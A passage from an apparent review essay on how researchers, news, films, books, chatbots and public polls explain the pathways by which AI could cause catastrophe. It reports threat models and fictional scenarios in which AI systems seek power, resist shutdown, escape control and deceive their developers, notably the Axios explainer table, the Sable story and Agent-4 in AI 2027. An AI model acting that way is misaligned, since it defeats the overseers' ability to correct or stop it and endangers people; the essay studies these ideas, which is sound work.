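Field also ran an experiment, which in principle avoids the problem of reverse causation because chance decided who read what. Each respondent read one of four short passages:

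- an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook
- an older warning by Bill Joy that mostly concerns other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the frightening scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing.

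Explanations by respected authors did not change more minds, but this is only weak evidence that scepticism has a main cause other than not knowing the arguments. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing a body of research. Only 87 respondents continued past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field measured opinions rather than comprehension, so the results don't distinguish readers who understood the argument and rejected it from readers who learned nothing. Some readers objected to the reasoning itself, including one who complained that the passage extrapolated a trend without addressing whether it would level off. Van Erven's demand for a mechanism is also an objection to the argument and doesn't show that he hasn't heard it.

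### How researchers respond to a ready-made argument

Earlier studies mostly presented AI researchers with the arguments and asked what they thought. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts this way. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Field later drew the nine survey statements from 42 of these interviews, so the statements reflect objections that researchers had raised, such as that people could simply turn off a badly behaved system.

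In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues put similar questions to many more people. They summarised Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is close to the problem of the imperfect measure. Among respondents, 41% considered this a very important problem and another 13% ranked it among the most important in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

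Researchers were less convinced by a later step in Carlsmith's argument, that AI systems would seek power. The survey listed 11 traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. Carlsmith's argument also depends on it being hard to give a machine the right goal, which a typical respondent accepted. A respondent could therefore take alignment seriously as a problem and still expect no takeover.

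The survey gave respondents the arguments, so these results do not show how well respondents already knew them. Agreeing with a summary is evidence of recognition, the lowest level of the scale proposed earlier.

Answers to two of the survey's questions suggest that many respondents did not have a settled view of how AI could cause harm. The survey asked some people for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power, and asked others for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second probability can't be higher than the first, which also covers cases such as someone deliberately using AI to kill everyone. Yet the median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one, and 51% of those asked the narrower question answered at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the broader one.

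The difference of four percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. But respondents who had worked through the possible causes would have treated loss of control as one part of the total, and there is no sign of this in the answers. Naming a cause may have helped respondents imagine the outcome and so made it seem more likely.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the median probability the 1,580 respondents gave for extinction or a comparable loss of power had doubled to 10%. About a quarter of them gave 25% or more. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. Respondents were more pessimistic than in the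 earlier survey, but they did not necessarily know more about what could cause these outcomes.

Many AI researchers think other people misunderstand the field. In 2023, 55% of those surveyed said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. Some concerns surely do come from misunderstandings. In Field's survey, one respondent said the top misconception was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. This is also a misconception about the specialists' argument, which does not require AI to be conscious or malicious.

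### What researchers say worries them most

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,718 answers. They read the answers themselves and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer.

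No single worry dominated the answers. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Fewer answers concerned the public misunderstanding AI (5.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%).

The team cites the 3.4% to counter the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. As in the Delphi study, the figure depends on how the team divided the subject into categories. It classified "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but classified a worry about humans eventually losing power as AI becomes more capable as disempowerment, which accounted for another 1.0%. Adding these two categories to alignment and control gives at most 8.4%, which is more than twice 3.4% but still a small minority.

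Asking people for their greatest worry can't measure their understanding, because they may understand risks that worry them less. A researcher who could describe every step from a badly chosen reward to an AI system that nobody can switch off might still answer "fake news", because fake news is already here. The question also leaves out people's second and third greatest worries. The AI Impacts survey five months later found that about half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparable. The samples differ, but the two results are compatible, because a person can take a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about disinformation.

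Researchers' worries also vary with their beliefs about what is possible. Only 1% of researchers who did not think AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 5% of those who did. The sceptics were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). A researcher who doubts Carlsmith's first premise, that such systems will be possible and affordable to build, has little reason to worry about the later steps in the argument, even if they understand them well.

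Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of harmful, excessive or careless use. Karanam, who read thousands of answers as the project's main coder, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people worried about misuse gave specific cases. They usually didn't make clear who would misuse AI, whether it would be deliberate, or what would happen as a result. One typical answer, which could apply to many other tools, called AI a powerful tool "which can be misused in the wrong hands".

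A few respondents described a mechanism. One wrote that systems which find patterns in biased historical data will spread the bias and deepen inequality. That answer includes a cause, an effect and a place to intervene (the data). It shows that the format left room for a short causal chain, but respondents were asked only what worried them, not how it would happen, so those who left out the steps may still have known them. Most researchers did not volunteer causal detail, and a follow-up question such as "Who would do that, and what would happen next?" would have shown whether they had any to give.

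The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) invited 99,516 people and analysed responses from 4,260, or about 4%. The 7.6% response rate they report matches the number who started the survey. AI Impacts criticises the team for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure the resulting bias. The team criticises AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict catastrophes, which they think reveals little about the range of opinion. Both criticisms are reasonable, although neither method would show what researchers know about causes.

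The UCL answers are also more than two years old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves have also become more common since the survey, so more researchers may now worry about AI acting without supervision.

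### AI that speeds up AI research

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about one part of the pathway to harm, the use of AI to do AI research. They published the results in March 2026 in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

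Seventeen participants described a similar sequence. First, AI tools make human researchers faster, mainly by writing code, but people still have to direct and check the work. Then AI takes over whole parts of a project while people decide its overall direction. Finally, AI systems propose ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results without help. One professor said that people become the bottleneck at that point and companies will try to remove them.

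In the last stage, AI systems could design a better AI system, which could then design its own successor faster, and so on. Specialists call an extreme version of this an intelligence explosion. Participants disagreed about how far the process would go. Many pointed to possible limits, most often computing power, because even a brilliant automated researcher has to wait for chips to run its experiments. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what is worth researching, and often expected the second to be harder for AI.

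Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger worse. One participant said it "speeds up other threat models". In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop too fast for regulators, institutions or anyone's understanding of it to keep up. Six worried about the concentration of power, because the first company or country to automate its AI research might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

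This causal explanation is more detailed than almost anything in the UCL answers, but it doesn't explain how the harm itself would happen. Faster research causes a disaster only when combined with something else, such as a misaligned system or a criminal with a new weapon, so it plays the same part as competition did for the Delphi panel. A participant could describe the feedback loop correctly without knowing how the resulting system would hurt anyone. Participants did say that faster research would leave less time to deal with flaws, so one that people would have found and fixed in five years might have to be found in five months. At least half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view also expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, and outsiders cannot look for flaws in a system they don't know exists.

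The interviewers had supplied part of the mechanism by giving participants a definition of an intelligence explosion that included the self-sustaining loop, and by asking whether AI might produce research that made it better at research. They asked about risks after a long conversation about automated research. A person who has just spent half an hour thinking about that subject is more likely to rank it among the most urgent dangers. The participants' description of the stages is better evidence of what they knew than their ranking is.

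They were also unusual researchers. Field and colleagues recruited many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through other participants, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed. Cybernews, a technology news site, tried to get a broader picture by surveying 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. About a quarter thought that AI could already improve itself. The sample is too small for these percentages to be precise.

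The clearest split in the interviews was between companies and universities. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were less worried. Every company researcher reported regular discussions of the subject at work, and some said their managers encouraged them. One academic said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

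Field and colleagues offer several explanations for the split between company researchers and academics. Company researchers have watched successive models overcome the objections of a few years earlier and have seen systems that the public has not. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember how often AI has fallen short of its promises. People who already believe in rapid progress may also leave universities for the companies, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Only the first explanation would mean that company researchers know more about the pathway, since the others would produce the same split even if both groups knew the same amount.

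Regular discussion at work doesn't guarantee that everyone absorbs the argument, either. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Coxon as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understand them well. This is one departing employee's impression, and Coxon may have mistaken colleagues' doubts about the danger for ignorance of it.

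## How news, film, books and chatbots describe the pathways

Most people outside the field hear about the dangers of AI from news stories, films, popular books and, increasingly, chatbots, rather than from threat models. Researchers have counted which dangers appear in news and film, but they have rarely recorded whether a story explains how the danger would come about. Finding that out requires comparing each causal step in individual works with specialist accounts.

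### Which dangers the news covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined English-language articles about AI from news sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms in each article. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, about half (50.6%) covered societal risks, mostly economic damage and deception. Only 7.2%, or less than 3% of all 42,853 AI articles in the sample, covered existential risks, a category that included misalignment and loss of control.

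The University College London team that surveyed AI researchers objected to the prominence of existential risk in the media. The topic gets little coverage when measured by number of articles. But an article count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone read, and this one ends almost two years before the public warnings of September 2026.

The classification was also rough. The researchers checked 1,060 of the harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. They dropped six of their 12 categories because the model identified them poorly. One of the dropped categories was for risks to do with power, so the study can't show how often the news describes anything like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

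GPT-4o did much better with the seven broad domains of the AI Risk Repository. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used these domains to classify harms in 12,385 articles from six countries. Of the US articles, 37% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered the safety failures and limitations of AI systems.

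However, articles in the same category could describe different dangers. Left-leaning American outlets covering safety failures wrote about chatbots whose guardrails are easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping control. Right-leaning outlets covering malicious use accused the government of using AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning ones worried about AI spreading far-right content. Allaham and colleagues found very few left-leaning articles about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. An American who reads mainly left-leaning outlets could therefore read a lot about malicious use without coming across the weapons pathway, which the Delphi panel ranked among the most severe risks.

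Both studies left out paywalled articles, which excludes much of the leading newspapers' work. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) looked at three leading US newspapers and found that their coverage was cautious in tone and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes another study of three newspapers, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. These comparisons convey how large the danger might be, but not what would cause it. The nuclear comparison may even mislead readers about the cause, because a bomb has no goals of its own and is therefore a better model of misuse than of loss of control.

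### Conscious machines on screen

Critics often claim that films teach people to expect a conscious, hostile machine. There is good evidence that AI in films resembles a person, weaker evidence that it is usually hostile, and almost no evidence about what audiences learn from it.

Hammele's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film* analysed 71 Western feature films from 1970 to 2020 and found that they almost always humanise AI and use it to stand for something else. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising exaggerated claims about AI, cites a study of the 134 highest-rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots in those films, 74 had a humanoid shape. In a common plot, people treat self-aware robots that want to survive as inferior, and the resulting conflict threatens humanity. Because the study was about robots, it would have missed an AI without a body.

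AI is a threat in fewer than half of the 70 films counted in Hammele's research, which Kurpicz-Briki (2024) reports in *Threat, liberation and relationship*. It endangers the whole of society in 15 films and individuals in another 14. In 21 films the AI needs saving from people who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it, and the other 20 are about relationships, mostly romances. Only about a fifth of the films therefore show the kind of threat that worries specialists in existential risk. This count, too, leaves out audience size, and *The Terminator* probably reached more people than most of the romances.

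From the 1970s to the 1990s, dangerous AI was portrayed as physically strong or hard to destroy, while in the 2010s it was more often cunning, manipulative or well connected. The later portrayal is closer to specialist accounts, in which an AI system would need to persuade people and hide what it was doing.

Filmmakers and writers have practical reasons for making AI look human. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) points out that film needs bodies and stories need conflict. A system that quietly optimises the wrong measure on a server would be hard to film. Hermann's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) similarly argues that science fiction offers drama for a human audience, not a forecast.

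Some films get part of the pathway right. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, the military system Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. In specialists' accounts, a system may also resist being shut down, but it does so because staying on is useful for reaching its goal, and it doesn't have to be self-aware. *2001: A Space Odyssey* is closer to these accounts because the trouble starts with people's instructions. The ship's computer, HAL, has received conflicting instructions about its mission, as the sequel explains, and it kills members of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) counts HAL among the subtler and more rational portrayals of AI, and notes that most essayists on the risks of superintelligence explicitly reject the "robot uprising".

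The idea that uncontrollable AI would be conscious appears in academic work as well as in film. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 scholarly papers and found that a considerable share defined uncontrollable AI by properties such as consciousness or sentience. One paper assumed that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. A survey respondent who expects a conscious machine could therefore have got the idea from an academic journal, although a film is the more likely source.

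None of these studies measured what audiences learned. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, they paired the hope that AI will give its owners power over others with the fear that it will turn against them. They argue that such perceptions can influence how people develop and regulate AI. This is plausible, but a survey of works can't test it. The Royal Society also warned that "false fears may misdirect public debate", based on four workshops with more than 150 experts.

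To test the effect of films about AI properly, researchers would randomly assign people to watch one or a film about something else, then ask both groups to explain how AI could cause harm. Comparing science-fiction fans with everyone else would not be enough, because people who already find intelligent machines frightening or fascinating may choose to watch science fiction.

### An explainer from Axios

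News articles can be judged by the same standard as threat models, at least when they are presented as explanations of how AI could cause harm. On 9 September 2026, after AI researchers publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, Axios published a short explainer titled *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The table compares it with the specialist accounts described earlier.

| Link | In the explainer | What a specialist might add or dispute |
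|---|---|---|
| Companies build the system quickly | Stated: investors, bosses and rivals put pressure on them | Little dispute |
| The system gets an unintended goal | Skipped: the AI is dangerous "if" it is misaligned | Training rewards a measure that differs from the real aim |
| It seeks power and resists shutdown | States that it could, but not why it would | Power helps with many goals, but this may not lead an AI to pursue it |
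| It becomes much more capable | Stated: AI helps to build better versions of itself | A shortage of computing power could slow this down |
| It escapes control | Lists the abilities it would need and notes that today's systems can't do it | Monitoring and limits on access might contain it |
| It does catastrophic harm | Stated: weapons, cyberattacks or centralised power | Killing everyone would be very hard, but taking power could require far fewer deaths |

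The explainer covers the beginning and end of the pathway but leaves out most of the middle. The second and third links distinguish loss of control from an ordinary malfunction, and readers who aren't told why they would happen have to supply their own explanation. That may well be the one from films, that the machine becomes conscious and hates us.

One sentence also conflates two pathways by suggesting that a rogue AI could develop biological or chemical weapons "for nefarious actors". An AI system that nobody controls has no obvious reason to work for criminals, unless it is using them for its own purposes.

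The explainer's remedies have a similar problem. It suggests kill switches but doesn't discuss how to build one that would work on the AI it describes, which can resist attempts to shut it down. It also mentions nine strategies from RAND for stopping people from making biological weapons with AI, but these measures against misuse would do little about a system with a goal of its own.

The explainer correctly separates misuse from loss of control and says that nobody can calculate the odds scientifically. But it devotes more words to the odds than to the causes, giving the views of five well-known people, which range from "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to 99.99%. A reader who remembered all of it could name the danger and describe several late steps, but couldn't explain why an AI system would take them. That level of understanding falls between recall and a causal chain on the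 scale proposed earlier.

This is one short article, so it can't represent news coverage in general. Most articles about AI don't try to describe a pathway.

### Two longer stories

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mostly covers the links that the explainer skips. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than designing them, and so can't choose exactly what the systems will want. Their main comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food and ended up with people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. They expect training to produce AI systems with strange preferences in the same way, because those preferences happened to go with success. A system far more capable than people would then use the world's resources to satisfy its preferences, and people would die as a result.

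The book also tells a fictional story in which a company leaves a new AI called Sable working on hard mathematical problems, and it becomes capable enough to plan its escape. It later releases an engineered virus that causes cancer, which leaves the survivors dependent on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know only how the contest would end, not the details, as in Yudkowsky's chess comparison.

Critics mostly disputed two steps in the book's argument. Clara Collier, reviewing it in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument depends on AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable, and that the book does little to show this will happen. If progress were gradual, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point about sudden jumps. He also criticised the comparison with evolution, because developers can choose the training examples,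 test the results and try again, and added that a system with a slightly wrong goal won't necessarily try to take over. Thorstad similarly argued that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any cost.

*AI 2027*, an online scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, says much more about companies and governments. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, and a Chinese rival is only months behind. The American company trains its models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest, and one of them, Agent-4, ends up with goals of its own. Staff find evidence that it is working against them. A committee then has to decide whether to keep using it, knowing that a pause might let China catch up.

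The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and later AI systems take over more and more of the economy and the military and eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4 and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small group of people gains enormous power. Because the endings diverge at a single decision, a reader can see which step the disaster depends on and what would prevent it. Few popular accounts provide this information, which the highest level of the proposed scale requires.

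The best-known criticism of *AI 2027* concerned its speed. A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the forecasting model behind the dates and found that one of its curves rose towards infinity within a few years, almost regardless of the starting point. The authors accepted some of the criticism and revised the model. A later date would give people more time to notice and respond, which could change the rest of the story, but it wouldn't change how Agent-4 got its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, so they would object to a different step in the story, where AI systems gain control of factories and weapons within a few years.

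### What 241 language models answered

Chatbots are a newer source of explanations. On 6 November 2026, Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the extinction question from the AI Impacts survey to hundreds of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. He analysed the answers from 241 of them in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

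The models' median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, nine-tenths gave figures between 0% and 70%. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one.

Kauk also asked which of four options was the most likely primary cause. Loss of control, labelled "rogue AI", made up 88% of the answers, competitive pressure 10%, failures inside organisations 1%, and malicious use almost none.

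Kauk thinks these are probably not independent judgements, and that the models plausibly give something like an average of what people have written. The models learned from human-written text, including published surveys of experts, and their developers then trained them further to give suitable answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or similar. The researchers' median for this question in 2023 was 5%, so the models didn't simply repeat that published result, but figures around 10% are common elsewhere in the debate.

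If that is right, much of the text about AI and human extinction probably gives loss of control as the cause, though the study doesn't measure how much. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text most of the models were trained on, and later training could have strengthened one explanation and weakened others. Many of the models also share data and methods, so the 241 models are far from independent sources of evidence.

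The format of the question makes the agreement look even stronger. In the 2020 survey of specialists, the median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems have unintended goals. If 241 people all held that view and had to pick one cause, they would all pick rogue AI, even though each saw a 50% chance that the cause was something else. The options also overlap. The description of competitive pressure included companies automating labour until people depend on AI, so gradual disempowerment fit under competition, although people would lose control in that case too.

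Kauk warns that chatbots may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist. The concern is reasonable, but most users don't ask for a number and a choice among four causes, as the study did. They might ask "Could AI kill us all?" and get several paragraphs. The study also asked each model for an explanation of up to 150 words, and Kauk has published them all. Somebody could score these for causal steps to see whether they include a reason for an AI system to seek power or omit it, as the explainer did.

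### Whose interests the stories serve

Some critics think the main question about these stories is who benefits from them. Bareis and colleagues argue that powerful companies promote the idea of superhuman AI to raise their own value. A company that warns its product might overpower humanity is also advertising how capable it is. Politicians and the public have limited attention, so dramatic stories about the future may leave less for present problems such as the dominance of a few technology companies. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually face.

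A warning can be true even when the person giving it profits from it, as when a locksmith warns about burglars. The claim that training produces unintended goals should be judged by experiments like those on o3, not by who gains from it. A company's interest in the answer is still a good reason to have outsiders repeat its experiments.

It is also unclear whether companies benefit overall. Bareis and colleagues cite California's SB 1047 as an example of catastrophe stories shaping policy. The bill would have required safety tests and made developers legally liable. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Vicsek and colleagues found that the tone in the American dailies was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own AI tools. This suggests that companies more often use the press to praise their products, though it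 doesn't rule out strategic warnings.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention and found that stories about existential risk did not distract people from AI's immediate harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). They studied the public, though, and legislators or funders with fixed budgets may behave differently.

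The critics have a stronger case about what the stories leave out. When AI appears as an independent character that decides to seize power, the story can omit the people who paid for it, released it and gave it access to other computers. Readers will then have trouble naming anyone who could have prevented the harm. *AI 2027* does include such people, with a committee making the decisive choice, and the Axios explainer at least mentions pressure from shareholders.

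## Surveys of the public

Pollsters have surveyed the public about AI many times, but they usually ask how worried people are or how likely they think a disaster is. A few surveys reveal more about what people know by asking them to name dangers without a prompt, give reasons for their opinions or answer factual questions about AI. No large survey seems to have asked the public to explain, step by step, how AI could cause a catastrophe.

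### Polls with fixed answers

In September 2026, as AI researchers warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, several pollsters asked Americans about the danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people.

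These answers measure how concerned people are or how likely they think harm is, not whether they understand what could cause it. Quinnipiac's question named the danger, and respondents only had to choose a level of concern. Someone who had read Carlsmith's report and someone who had only seen *The Terminator* could both answer "very concerned". Many respondents had also just heard the warnings. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but that news may not have explained how the harm would happen.

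Asking about a specific danger can also create some of the concern that a poll records. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race, before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 46% about AI, and a quarter about an alien invasion. Because the first question covered every cause, its figure should have been at least as high as the others. AI Impacts found a similar pattern when it asked researchers for probabilities.

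Respondents to that poll were not always concerned about threats they considered likely. For example, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

One of Quinnipiac's questions comes closer to asking about causes. It found that 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% must have had that concern without choosing autonomous agents as the greater worry. Some of them may have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus rather than a system that escapes control. Others may have feared both and chosen misuse because criminals already use AI.

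Answers to fixed questions can also look contradictory when they aren't. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports a 2023 survey in which 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people apparently agreed with both statements. They may have expected someone to use an obedient AI to kill everyone, or they may have agreed with whatever statements the survey presented. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required a follow-up question.

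Support for policies is just as hard to interpret. Quinnipiac found that 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, but they didn't have to say what a guardrail would be or which step towards harm it would prevent.

### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such dangers, has asked a more demanding question by having respondents list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The researchers count someone as aware of the risk from AI if any answer mentions AI, robots or computers, but "technology" alone does not count.

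In samples of 300 American adults, 7% named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. That survey is undated but probably took place in 2026, because the Observatory began work in 2021 and described itself as more than five years old at the time.

The upward trend is more reliable than any single percentage. With samples of this size, chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but is unlikely to explain the rise from 15% to 24%. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may hear more about AI than other Americans do. The Observatory calls its method rough, and says that some participants did not take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves.

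Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put almost the same question to a larger sample and weighted the answers to represent British adults. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, report that 9% of the 1,452 respondents named AI. Far more named climate change (58%), nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids or other cosmic events (25%).

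In 2023, YouGov gave the British public a list of possible causes of human extinction and let people pick up to three. About 17% chose AI. A smaller share named AI in a later survey that asked people to come up with causes themselves, even though its respondents generally gave more answers. Nearly all of them listed three causes, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average, and the share naming climate change rose from 38% to 58%. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people find extinction by AI plausible when they see it on a list but would not think of it themselves. Others may think of it but leave it out because they are afraid of looking silly.

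An open question tests recall better than a list does, but an answer of one or two words doesn't explain how the harm would happen. A respondent who answers "AI" could be thinking of a robot uprising, a computer error that starts a nuclear war, or the scenario specialists describe, in which a system has an unintended goal. The answer would count as recall on the scale proposed earlier, even though the respondent might be unable to explain it.

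The count can also miss people who have a causal pathway in mind. Someone who expects terrorists to use a chatbot to design a virus might write "man-made pandemic", which Elsey and Moss would have put in a separate category. A respondent who understands the argument for AI takeover but considers nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more likely would have no space left to mention AI takeover. When a reader raised this last problem with the Existential Risk Observatory, the survey's author accepted the point but doubted that it affected the results much.

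Asking for a probability instead may be worse. The Observatory also tried this, and found that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as a threat to human existence at all. Elsey and Moss mention an earlier survey by their organisation in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 at about 15%. Most people who give such a figure would probably not have mentioned AI in answer to an open question.

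### Reasons in people's own words

Asking people why they consider AI risky gives a better idea of how they think it could cause harm. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. The 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high then gave their main reason in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into themes. Of this group, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned inaccurate information, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

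Some of the answers explain how AI could cause harm. One man in his forties wrote that AI can easily fake a person's face and voice, so criminals could steal identities or make innocent people appear to have said things they hadn't. His answer includes an actor, a means and a result. A man in his sixties wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", because the technology will develop faster than anyone can anticipate its effects. Expert panels have made much the same argument about fast progress.

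Pew used the second answer as an example of concern about control, but that answer is about slow governments rather than a machine that resists being switched off. Both fears could fall under the same theme, so the 17% doesn't show how many people were thinking of loss of control in the specialists' sense. The 17% is also a share of only the people who rated the risks as high, which makes it about 10% of all adults. Pew published only a few answers, so it is unclear how many of the others contained any causal detail.

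*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) identified 86 distinct fears among a sample of the American public. Most participants who worried about misinformation mentioned deepfakes, and one mentioned AI impersonating the voices of loved ones, the first step in voice-clone fraud.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and 31% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the main reasons for disagreeing, and an answer could contain more than one.

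| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | What it implies about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Nothing definite |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% | The chain fails somewhere, but the respondent need not say where |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Today's systems lack the necessary abilities |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | People will always be able to correct or stop it |
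| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Nothing definite |
| AI is not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough | 5% | A dangerous system would need one of these traits |

The wording may partly explain the most common reason, since the statement prompts respondents to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents who objected to the comparison could still have thought that AI was dangerous. One of them considered governments using AI against their own people a much greater danger than rogue AI.

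Respondents who trusted in human control made claims that can be checked. Several said that AI can do only what people program it to do. If true, this would rule out unintended goals, except those a programmer wrote in by mistake. Another pointed out that companies already filter illegal and sexual content out of chatbots' answers. This is evidence of control, but filters sometimes fail, and a chatbot that obeys a filter may not have the goals its makers wanted. One respondent admitted not understanding AI well and asked why nobody could just shut off the computer running it. Specialists would answer that a capable system would have a reason to prevent the shutdown because of instrumental convergence.

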